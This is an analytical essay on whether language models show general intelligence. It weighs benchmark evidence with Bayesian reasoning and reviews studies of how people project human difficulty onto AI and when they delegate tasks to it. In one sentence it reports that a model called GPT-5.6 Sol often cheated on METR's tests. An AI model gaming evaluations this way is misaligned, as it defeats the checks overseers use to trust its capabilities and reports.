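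In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a related argument. Developers build language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so he considers it circular to treat that appearance as evidence of thought. This is a good objection to relying on fluent conversation, but it has less force when someone can check the result regardless of how it looks, such as by testing whether a program runs. Salvaggio accepts that it is hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can code from one that can.

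### An explanation that leaves intelligence out

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, rejects the comparison between people and models. Scientists don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, so we have no competing explanation when we attribute intelligence to people. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistical optimisation of next-word prediction. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without appealing to intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for a system's behaviour.

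Explaining how a system does something doesn't show that the system can't do it. Deep Blue's builders knew how it chose its moves, and it still beat the world chess champion. No computer program could pass Vannacci's test, because some mechanism always explains what a program does. People would fail it too if neuroscientists completely explained human behaviour.

"Next-word prediction" also describes what developers train a model to do, but doesn't specify what the model learns in order to do it. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists never showed the board, but the researchers found that the model's internal activity represented the position of the pieces, which is useful for predicting legal moves. The experiment shows that a system trained only to predict the next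 item can come to track what the items are about, though we can't infer from one model of one game how a large model answers a law exam.

Gilestro, a neurobiologist, accuses critics of *transparency bias*. He says they dismiss a neural network's abilities as "mere calculation" because they can see its mathematics, but think more highly of the brain because its workings are harder to see. In his view, transparency should make us more confident that a system is doing something interesting. Whether it should depends on what we find. We should be more confident that a model can add numbers it wasn't trained on if we find a general method for addition inside it, and less confident if we find a table of memorised sums.

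Vannacci is right that knowing how developers made a system can change how strongly its successes count as evidence. But a success with a lower Bayes factor can still be evidence. Someone who thinks the mechanism explains everything should be able to predict which tasks the models will fail.

### Whether models' behaviour is as good

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the second premise. They say that benchmarks, which developers increasingly train models for, isolate narrow skills, whereas general intelligence means being flexible and reliable in new situations. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test through conversational tricks and the gullibility of its judges. They also describe pigeons that learnt to tell whether photographs had people in them, even photographs they had never seen,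 though few would infer from this that pigeons reason abstractly.

These examples show that success on a test doesn't guarantee general intelligence. This is consistent with the argument of Chen and colleagues, who say that no single test is decisive and that the evidence accumulates. The case for a pigeon's general intelligence would be much stronger if it could translate contracts and prove theorems as well as sort photographs.

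Quattrociocchi and colleagues also point to an economic forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The forecast is weak evidence about intelligence, because productivity also depends on cost, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise. They say that models still have trouble with novelty, but that claim is harder to defend now that GPT-6 Astra has succeeded at learning the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Their complaint about reliability has held up better. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests, and an employer would not consider a worker who did that reliable.

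Readers have interpreted one study they cite in different ways. Loru and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, asked six language models and a group of people to judge the reliability of news sources, and compared their answers with expert ratings. According to Gilestro, the models agreed with the experts on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sources, while the people classified sources at about chance level. He considers this a clear success for the models, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues see a warning in it, because the models gave confident verdicts even when the evidence was thin or conflicting, whereas people often withheld judgement.

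Both readings can be right about different claims. The models were better at matching expert ratings of these sources. That doesn't show they would judge an unknown source well, since they may have relied on what their training data said about the known ones. Researchers could test this by inventing news sites, or by changing the names of real ones, and checking whether the models' ratings still matched the experts'.

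The truth of the second premise also depends on which abilities count. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They reject the objection that language models have no bodies as anthropocentric, and argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if it could speak to us only by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this puzzling because the definition refers to what people can do. The radio alien might be intelligent without being able to do almost everything that people can.

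Critics have also argued that general intelligence requires forming one's own goals. Chen and colleagues reply with the example of the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers every question accurately but speaks only when asked. Such an oracle would have great breadth and depth on the tasks it received, but its answers wouldn't show that it could notice a problem nobody had raised, as a good lawyer must.

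The philosopher Brian Leiter offers another legal example on his blog, Leiter Reports. He says language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes act on political preferences or views about social policy that they leave out of their written opinions, and he thinks models trained on those opinions can't learn about these motives. One commenter replies that this would be ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, and another notes that developers now train models in many other ways. In any case, law students also have general intelligence, so Leiter's example doesn't refute the second premise.

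Other definitions give different answers. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues that rates AI systems on breadth and depth. In 2024, they rated leading models "Emerging AGI" and found no deployed system at the next level, "Competent AGI". Models have improved a great deal since, but a stricter definition still puts the arrival of AGI later. *Turing cycles*, a short reply to the parity argument, concludes that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities and that current AI has it in one sense but not another.

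### Three meanings of "the same standard"

The third premise says that it is bias to ask more of machines than of people. "The same standard" could mean any of three things:

- **The same rule of updating.** The observer multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor in both cases.
- **The same required probability.** The observer accepts the claim at the same level of confidence in both cases.
- **The same amount of evidence.** The person and the machine have to pass the same tests, the same number of times.

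An observer who follows the first two may still have to break the third. Suppose a law firm wants to be 95% sure that a candidate can do the wider legal work, and gives the student and the AI system the same prior of 0.5. In the earlier example, passing the published exam had a Bayes factor of 30 for the student and 2 for the system. One pass is enough for the student, but the system would need at least five. If the firm gave both candidates one exam and treated their results alike, it would ignore what it knows about how each might have passed.

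If the firm instead gave the system an unseen exam on which a pass also had a Bayes factor of 30, one pass would be enough. The firm therefore needs more evidence for the system than for a person only while the rival explanations for their passes differ.

The required probability should depend on the cost of mistakes. Let $C$ be the loss from accepting an incapable candidate and $B$ the loss from rejecting a capable one. Accepting is the better choice when the probability $p$ of capability satisfies

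$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If accepting an incapable candidate causes the same loss as rejecting a capable one, any probability of capability above 0.5 is enough to accept. This threshold might suit a firm that wants first drafts for a lawyer to check. If the candidate will file court documents without supervision, the loss from accepting an incapable one might be 19 times the loss from rejecting a capable one, which raises the required probability to 0.95.

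The formula is the same for people and machines, but the losses may differ. Thousands of firms can use copies of one AI system, and a fault in it would then affect all of them. Overestimating one graduate's ability does less damage. But a firm can stop using software in an afternoon, while replacing an employee may take months. These differences depend on the particular use, so they don't justify a general rule that machines need more proof.

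The third premise is therefore correct that the same rule of updating should apply to people and machines, since using different rules would be inconsistent. But it is wrong about the amount of evidence, and the parity argument depends on the premise being right about this, because it draws the same conclusion about people and machines from similar behaviour.

### Extraordinary claims

Sceptics often justify a stricter test with a saying made popular by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior, and the Bayes factor it needs is the required odds divided by the prior odds. The figures below are for a required probability of 0.95.

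| Prior | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 171 |
| 0.01 | 1,881 |

Several ordinary test results can together provide enough evidence. Four independent tests with a Bayes factor of 10 each have a combined factor of 10,000, which raises even a prior of 0.01 to about 0.99.

A low prior also counts only once. Suppose a sceptic gives a claim a probability of 0.01 and then sees results with a combined Bayes factor of 100. The probability should now be about 0.5, so the claim is no longer extraordinary. Someone who resets the probability to 0.01 before each new result will never change their mind, however much evidence there is.

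People who agree that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence can still disagree about which claim is extraordinary. Many would say it is the claim that a machine has general intelligence. Gilestro thinks it is more extravagant to suppose that a system could show every functional sign of understanding without understanding anything. Each side asks the other for more evidence, so both need to give reasons for their priors.

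Different claims about the same model can also have different priors. It would now be surprising if a leading model could not summarize a contract competently. The claim that it could replace the lawyer has a much lower prior, and a good summary doesn't raise that probability by much.

### Default assumptions in animal research

Researchers who study animals have long argued about where the burden of proof should lie. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule that became known as *Morgan's canon*, which says that we should never explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Many experimenters have followed it by taking as their null hypothesis that the animal lacks the ability being tested. They keep this assumption unless the data would be improbable if it were true.

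The choice of null hypothesis can decide the outcome of a small experiment. Suppose a crow is tested for an ability by choosing between two cups 12 times, and it would be right half the time without the ability and 70% of the time with it. At the usual 5% level, a researcher whose null hypothesis is that the crow lacks the ability will reject it only if the crow gets at least 10 right, which a crow with the ability would do only 25% of the time. If the null hypothesis is instead that the crow has the ability, the researcher will reject it only if the crow gets 5 or fewer right.

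If the crow gets 8 right, neither researcher can reject their own null hypothesis. If each keeps believing theirs, they will draw opposite conclusions from the same data. The Bayes factor is 1.9 in favour of the ability, so the result is slight evidence that the crow has it, and both researchers should run more trials.

The primatologist Frans de Waal was a prominent critic of the sceptical default. Gilestro explains that de Waal coined the word *anthropodenial* for rejecting humanlike explanations of animal behaviour regardless of the evidence. De Waal also used the argument from simplicity against the sceptics, arguing that if two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they have similar motives. In 2008 the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick suggested dropping the canon and preferring whichever explanation the evidence favours, or none if it favours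 neither.

Fitzpatrick's advice seems right for AI too. It is sensible to design tests that a system can't pass by memory or shortcuts. But if a test can't distinguish these from real ability, a pass doesn't show that the system used a shortcut. Morgan later added that we may explain an action by a higher faculty if we already have independent evidence that the animal has it. Similarly, a model's record on other tasks can make a simple explanation of its latest success less plausible.

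De Waal's argument from related species is harder to apply to language models, because they share no ancestors with us. Gilestro replies that octopuses are intelligent although their ancestors separated from ours more than 600 million years ago. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects on the grounds of evolutionary distance. But language models are trained on large amounts of human writing, so they are much more likely than octopuses to produce intelligent-looking behaviour by copying ours, and we have more reason to check them for copying.

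### Group statistics and fairness

Maudlin's argument uses a fact about the group a test-taker belongs to. Judging people this way often seems unfair. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) studied a case in which fairness and accuracy conflict. They told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. Either could be a nurse, since nurses perform some minor surgery. But about two thirds of doctors in the United States are men, so with no other information, the man is somewhat more likely to be a doctor. Even so, 93% of the participants said that the two were equally likely, and they rated someone who chose the man as unfair and unintelligent.

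In another experiment, new participants imagined a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They estimated the probability that each was the doctor, learnt what one of them had done, and estimated it again. The table shows the average answers of those who learnt about surgery.

| Probability of being the doctor | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| After learning of the surgery | 86% | 78% |
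| What Bayes' rule gives from the participants' own estimates | 88% | 72% |

Beforehand, participants who judged a man gave him an average probability of 69%, while those who judged a woman gave her 30%. Both groups used the same rule of updating and considered surgery about equally good evidence (their Bayes factors were nearly the same), so their conclusions differed mostly because of these priors.

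Cao and colleagues note that base rates can become irrelevant to accuracy. If only doctors could perform surgery, we would know that anyone who had performed it was a doctor, and knowing the person's sex would add nothing. Similarly, if an AI system had drafted 10,000 contracts and lawyers had checked them all, knowing that the drafter was an AI would hardly change our prediction about the next contract of the same kind. It could still change our prediction about how well the system would interview clients.

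People sometimes have good reason to ignore a base rate even when it would improve accuracy. In criminal trials it is illegal to use a defendant's group to assess guilt. Judging individuals by their group can deepen existing inequalities, since those who start with a disadvantage then face more doubt. Cao and colleagues also cite research in which women had to meet a higher threshold than men to show competence. A difference in base rates can't justify requiring a higher probability of competence from women than from men for the same job.

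Most of these reasons concern the interests of the people being judged. Gilestro sets aside whether language models have such interests and says that wrongly denying their intelligence would be mainly an intellectual mistake. If so, fairness gives us little reason to ignore accurate statistics about AI systems.

Nobody has accurate statistics on how many AI systems have general intelligence. We can't count them the way we can count male doctors, because which systems qualify is the point in dispute. It is also unclear which systems to include in the comparison group. A prior drawn from calculators, chess programs and the chatbots of 2020 would be low, but those systems have little in common with current models. Anyone who uses "it's only an AI" as a base rate should say which systems they mean and why they expect the new one to resemble them.

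### The mimicry trap

Gilestro believes that much scepticism about AI rests on an old kind of prejudice. In what he calls the *mimicry trap*, critics define real intelligence so that certain beings can never qualify, and then dismiss whatever those beings do as imitation. His main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman who published a book of poems in 1773. Boston printers had refused it because they didn't believe an African woman could have written it. Gilestro describes how eighteen prominent men questioned her about the classics and her own work, and then signed a statement that she was the author. Some historians doubt that this examination took place as a single event, but her book did include the signed statement, which white poets didn't have to provide.

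Thomas Jefferson later wrote that the poems were "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro thinks Jefferson was conceding that the poems were good while denying that there was a mind behind them. The phrase sounds more like contempt for their quality, so Jefferson is an imperfect example of the trap. The printers are a better example, because they saw excellent poems and rejected the obvious explanation for them based on who had written them.

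Gilestro sees a parallel only in the reasoning and says the moral situations aren't comparable. Wheatley's detractors attributed her skill to the household and library where she had learnt, and critics of language models call what the models have learnt from their training data "contamination". Gilestro adds that nobody discounts a human expert's knowledge because it came from books.

We discount an expert's exam result when the expert has seen the paper in advance. For a student or a model, reading law books is education, but reading the answers to tomorrow's exam is cheating. A critic makes the mistake that Gilestro describes by using "contamination" for everything a model has learnt, but not by using it for leaked questions.

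He goes too far in calling the contamination objection "unfalsifiable by design", because his own paper describes a test of it. Feng and colleagues ran an AI system on 700 of Paul Erdős's open problems, found five solutions that seemed new, and checked the system's reasoning for signs that it had taken them from the literature. Evaluators can also set fresh questions, and the objection becomes unfalsifiable only if a sceptic refuses to count success on them.

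Gilestro also argues that the language model Llama 3.1 70B is too small to have stored all its training text, so it must have learnt general patterns. The model takes up about 140 gigabytes, while the text took up perhaps 4,000 to 15,000 gigabytes, or 30 to 100 times as much. But, as with the lookup table, size doesn't rule out a memorised exam. If an exam with its answers takes up 100 kilobytes, 140 gigabytes would hold more than a million of them.

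Gilestro's charge is most convincing against arguments that settle by definition whether models are intelligent. He discusses the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who says language models have no intelligence at all, even though people often can't distinguish their text from human writing. On Gilestro's reading, Floridi defines intelligence as working with meanings and describes the models as working only with the form of a text, so no performance could count against his view. Philosophers may define the word this way, but the conclusion then can't help us predict which tasks a model will fail.

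Gilestro ends with a checklist of warning signs. Two of his questions are useful for anyone who doubts a result. They ask what evidence would change the doubter's mind and whether the doubter would apply the same test to people. Two of the other signs are too broad, because he is suspicious of objections about how a system works or what it learnt from, and both kinds of objection often concern real differences in how the system will do on new tasks.

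### When people face the same suspicion

Critics asked whether they would treat people the same way have a better answer than Gilestro suggests, because surprising claims about people do attract scrutiny. Suppose a student with poor marks hands in a perfect essay. The teacher thinks 2% of such students cheat, a cheat would hand in a perfect essay half the time, and an honest student with this record would do so once in 500 times. The essay is then 250 times as probable if the student cheated, which raises the probability of cheating from 2% to 84%.

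The teacher should then give the student an oral exam on the essay. If an honest author would do well 90% of the time and a cheat 10% of the time, a good performance lowers the probability of cheating to 0.36. A second good performance on different questions lowers it to 0.06. The teacher has asked this student for much more evidence than an average student with an average essay would need, but used the same rule for both.

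The scrutiny of Wheatley was wrong because the printers doubted her on the basis of a false belief about Africans, and because some readers kept their doubts after she had answered them. Questioning an author is not wrong in itself, and critics of an AI system can avoid both faults by giving evidence for their suspicion and naming a test that, if passed, would end it.

### Moving the goalposts

Critics of AI have often stopped treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it. Gilestro gives chess, Go, professional exams and the Mathematical Olympiad as examples, and quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. He thinks many critics decided on their conclusion in advance and change their criteria to protect it.

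The calculation depends on whether critics change their hypothesis before or after they see a result. Suppose a sceptic starts with a probability of 0.1 that machines have general intelligence and names five milestones in advance. If machines have reached the earlier milestones, the sceptic expects them to reach the next one with probability 0.95 if they have general intelligence and 0.5 if they don't. If they reach all five, the combined Bayes factor is about 25, and the probability of general intelligence rises to 0.73.

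Suppose that after each success the sceptic says that a machine without general intelligence was bound to manage it, and changes the 0.5 to 0.95. Each Bayes factor becomes 1, so the sceptic's probability never moves from 0.1. The hypothesis now fits every result only because the sceptic rewrote it each time, so it gets no credit for predicting successes that it originally made less likely.

The sceptic can legitimately change a milestone's Bayes factor after learning something besides the success itself. Deep Blue's method, for example, turned out to have little use outside similar games. If chess was one of the five milestones, the sceptic could reasonably set its Bayes factor to 1. The other four would still raise the probability to 0.59. This revision relies on evidence about one machine's method, so it doesn't justify dismissing the other successes without examining them.

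Some apparent changes of mind are disagreements between different people. Gilestro says critics largely abandoned the Turing test once models could pass it. But as he also notes, John Searle and Ned Block argued in 1980 and 1981, decades before any machine came close, that a machine could pass without understanding or intelligence. Someone who agrees with them today hasn't changed the standard in response to newer models.

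Researchers can also have good reasons to replace a test. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that choosing a permanent benchmark for a question makes no sense in science, because new theories call for more sensitive instruments. A new test is an improvement if it can distinguish between explanations that the old one couldn't, but it is suspect if its only advantage is that machines still fail it.

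People who believe AI has general intelligence can also shift the standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that AGI once meant flexible competence in unfamiliar environments, but some people now use it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do economically useful work. Someone who blames every failure on the prompt or the software, without testing whether a change would help, is protecting a hypothesis just as a sceptic does by explaining away every success.

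The definition of AGI has financial consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that under an agreement updated in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on when OpenAI reaches AGI. If OpenAI says it has reached AGI, a panel of experts must verify the claim. The panel could protect itself from suspicion that it adjusted the standard to confirm or reject the claim by publishing its tests and passing scores before OpenAI makes the announcement.

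## How people judge AI from samples of its work

Most people who use an AI system form an opinion of it after seeing a few of its answers, much as they would with a new colleague. Few test it as carefully as an expert panel would.

### How people judge each other

This method works well on people, at least in arithmetic. In *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues told 224 Americans whether each of five imaginary test-takers had solved one of 15 sums within 30 seconds, then asked them to predict success or failure on the other 14. Participants also did all the sums themselves, which showed how often people who solved a given sum also solved another. These rates accounted for 74% of the variation in the average predictions, and 72% among the 30% of participants who were worst at arithmetic.

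The predictions also had the pattern that Bayes' rule would produce. In the researchers' model, an observer starts with a bell-shaped distribution of possible abilities and updates it after seeing one result. The chance of success on a new sum is then

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{result}) = \int \Phi\left(\frac{\theta - \beta}{\varepsilon}\right) p(\theta \mid \text{result})\, d\theta$$

where $\theta$ is ability, $\beta$ is the difficulty of the new sum, $\varepsilon$ is the amount of luck involved, and $\Phi$ is the normal curve from the correlation model. In words, the observer works out the chance of success at each possible ability, then averages these chances, giving more weight to the abilities that now seem likely. As in item response theory, solving a hard sum raises the estimate more than solving an easy one.

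The researchers compared this model with two rules of thumb. Under the first, anyone who solves a sum has at least the ability it requires, and every higher level is equally likely. Under the second, their ability is a fixed distance above the sum's difficulty. The Bayesian model accounted for 89% of the variation in participants' average predictions, against 39% and 59% for the two rules. These figures describe predictions averaged over many people, which can be much more accurate than a typical person's. The researchers also fitted the model's starting beliefs to the participants' answers, so its fit to their predictions doesn't show that those beliefs were correct. The match with real results is better evidence that they were.

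A second study, with 354 people, tested whether observers also use speed. In the real results, the odds of solving another sum were about 1.7 times as high for people who had solved one under a 20-second limit as for people who had solved one under a 40-second limit. Participants' predictions hardly differed between the two limits. Mercier and colleagues conclude that people didn't seem to take speed into account, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because participants had to predict success on the new sums under the same limit as before, whereas the real results for those sums all came from the 40-second limit. Participants may have thought the faster test-taker was better at arithmetic but also expected more failures in 20 seconds, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

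### Human projection

Observers can make good predictions about other people partly because they know which sums people find hard. They know much less about what AI finds hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people fill this gap with *human projection*: they expect AI to find easy what people find easy, and hard what people find hard. In their model,

$$\text{perceived difficulty for AI} = \lambda \times \text{difficulty for people} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{difficulty for AI}$$

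where $\lambda$ runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for complete projection. Suppose 10% of people fail a problem and an AI system fails it half the time. An observer with a $\lambda$ of 0.75 would expect the system to fail it 20% of the time.

Projection can be a reasonable response to ignorance. Suppose an observer's first guess about a task's difficulty for AI is its difficulty for people, and the observer then gets an imprecise clue about the true value. If the guess has variance $\sigma_H^2$ and the clue has variance $\sigma_s^2$, the best way to combine them gives

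$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_H^2}$$

If the clue has three times the variance of the guess, $\lambda$ is 0.75. The observer should project less when the clue has lower variance.

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for AI differs from their difficulty for people. They collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and it failed about a fifth of both the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard. Many of the problems weren't available online, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

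In the first experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered each one correctly. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, the predicted chance of success fell by about 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low.

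Participants thought that ChatGPT was better at mathematics than people, and a better test-taker should be less affected by difficulty, so the smaller slope for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean that they projected only half of the difficulty. Among participants who judged people, the predictions of the most optimistic 10% fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as the predictions for ChatGPT.

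Dreyfuss and Raux then showed each participant a result on one easy or hard problem and asked for a new prediction about a different, hard problem. The first problem's difficulty shifted predictions in the same direction for people and ChatGPT. The differences, estimated from the slopes in their analysis and the average difficulty of the problems, were roughly as follows.

| Comparison | Judging a person | Judging ChatGPT |
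|---|---|---|
| Extra rise after a hard success instead of an easy one | 16 points | 13 points |
| Extra fall after an easy failure instead of a hard one | 11 points | 5 points |

An observer who knew that human difficulty had no bearing on ChatGPT's results would have treated a failure on an easy task the same as a failure on a hard one. But participants didn't know this, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error. They point out that someone who learnt about each task separately would avoid the false assumption but might take much longer to learn anything useful.

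GPT-3.5 is outdated, but that doesn't affect the finding about people, which concerns how they predict an AI system's results when they know little about which problems it tends to fail. How much projection misleads people does depend on the model. If a newer system fails mainly on problems that people also find hard, projection will help users predict its failures.

### Choosing what to delegate

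Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically why people may keep projecting even after they have seen many results. They consider a manager who assigns easy and hard tasks to people or to AI and knows how well people do. The manager sees the results of a choice and adopts the belief about the AI's ability that best explains them. The choice is stable if it is the best one given that belief. If the manager projects completely, using AI for only one type of task is never stable, even when it would be best.

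The Rasch model can illustrate this with the success rates from their second experiment. People solved 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy is to give the AI only the hard problems. But if we set human ability at 0, an AI that solves 66% of the hard problems has an ability of about 1.9 and should solve 96% of the easy ones, so a manager who believes this will give the AI the easy problems too.

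The AI then solves only 66% of the easy problems, a sign that something is wrong. But a manager who never questions the scale can only respond by lowering the estimate of the AI's ability. The estimate that best fits both results is about 0.9, which implies success rates of 90% on easy problems and 42% on hard ones. Both are higher than the human rates, so the manager keeps using AI for everything.

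Using no AI is always stable, because someone who never uses it gets no evidence that could correct a low opinion of it. Dreyfuss and Raux also show that if AI improves gradually, projection first delays its adoption and then leads people to use it for too many tasks.

Their second experiment tested whether people project less when AI seems less human. One group worked with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers as a chatbot does. The other group worked with the same AI, but the instructions described it as a black box and avoided any reference to humans. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to the AI or to a random person and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then decided who would do ten more problems of each type.

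| Final decision | Human-like AI (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both types (over-adoption) | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |

The difference in over-adoption has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 35 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that sample had misjudged which problems humans find harder, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the smaller sample in the table.

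The black-box description also lowered participants' initial expectations of the AI, which could have made them use it less, but adjusting for those expectations hardly changed the result. In the human-like group, people who expected the AI to do well on easy problems also tended to expect it to do well on hard ones. By the end of the experiment, this link had disappeared in the black-box group, which is a more direct sign of reduced projection.

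More than half of the participants made the best choice even with the human-like AI, which would not have happened if projection were complete. Most of them must have projected only partly or learnt from the results. The experiment therefore supports the idea that projection leads some people to use AI too widely, but not the prediction that everyone will use it either for everything or for nothing.

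### A chatbot for parents

The third experiment used real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey finds the closest match to a user's question in a list of prepared questions and displays its answer. People have checked all the answers, so Dewey's typical mistake is to give a good answer to a question the user didn't ask.

Suppose a parent asks Dewey which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but the first is a mistake a person might make. Dreyfuss and Raux had parents rate real answers on how useful they were and on how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. They then chose pairs of answers that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable the mistake seemed.

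In one study, 905 current or expectant parents saw three good answers followed by two bad ones. One group saw bad answers that were reasonable misunderstandings, while the other saw strange ones.

| Result | Reasonable mistakes | Strange mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used Dewey within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy also fell 80% further after strange mistakes than after reasonable ones. The choice of link is the stronger evidence about behaviour, because only about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other went on to use the chatbot.

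The experiment shows that people count strange errors against a chatbot more heavily than ordinary ones. It doesn't show by itself that they are wrong to do so, because a user who knows nothing about Dewey can't tell whether its strange mistakes are a sign of many others. In this case they weren't, since most of Dewey's answers were very useful.

### Which answers change people's minds

The mathematics problems in the first two experiments all belonged to one subject. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports a much broader survey, which collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry, moral scenarios and logic puzzles. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their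 estimate.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents didn't change their estimate at all. This seems sensible, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The result also shows that people don't treat every success as a sign of general intelligence. To find more pairs that did change people's estimates, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change estimates, and mostly used the pairs it picked in the next stage.

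The trained version of BERT predicted quite well which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method based only on whether the first answer was right. People's generalisations therefore follow patterns that depend on what the questions are about. BERT also predicted changes more often after wrong answers than after right ones (46% of pairs against 32%). For example, a right answer to a simple question about colours should hardly affect expectations about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer should lower them.

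Such patterns can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly concludes that the first model can do only arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics. If the user has 100 questions of each type, they give the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. They give the second model all 300, and it answers 200 correctly. The user is worse off with the second model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

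To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate people's confidence $b$ in each answer after seeing one other answer. They compared it with the result $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average of } [\,yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)\,]}{\text{average of } [\,y + \alpha(1-y)\,]}$$

The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. A user who cares equally about right and wrong answers has an $\alpha$ of 1 and gives the model any question it seems more than 50% likely to get right. A user with an $\alpha$ of 99 requires 99% confidence. The table shows three of the eight models tested.

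| Model | 50% confidence required | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when wrong answers counted most heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident about larger models after a short interaction.

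That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the models differ very little at the strictest setting, where the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the wrong answers. BERT's estimates imply that people would have a little over 60% confidence in wrong answers from either GPT-4 or Alpaca. The second and larger problem is that dividing by the formula's denominator removes the benefit of making fewer mistakes. Suppose GPT-4 would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and Alpaca would get 600 wrong. If people handed over 62% of the questions GPT-4 would get wrong and 61% of those Alpaca would get wrong, they would receive 124 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 366 from Alpaca.

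The result is therefore some evidence that people were slightly worse at spotting which questions GPT-4 would fail, but not that they would have received more wrong answers by using it. Both models are now old, and people may be more or less overconfident about current ones.

### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

Many people use one AI system for several kinds of work. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment on what 240 Americans learnt from doing three tasks in a row, in varying order, with what they believed was the same AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves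 or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

Participants' expectations carried over from one task to the next. For each additional 10 points of confidence at the end of one task, they started the next about 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4 points higher in a simpler one. Based on the main analysis, someone who finished a task with 90% confidence would start the next about 18 points higher than someone who finished with 30%.

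Part of this could reflect personality, since some people trust AI more than others regardless of how it performs. But the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted confidence at the start of the next, as long as the analysis left out participants' own estimates, so experience with the AI seems to have carried over too.

Biswas and colleagues call this irrational because they assume that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard is too strict, because the positive correlations between AI benchmarks give users some reason to expect a system that is good at one task to be good at another. The scripted accuracies in this experiment were unrelated, but participants could not have known that. Whether a carry-over of 30% is too much depends on how strongly the tasks are related in the systems people use.

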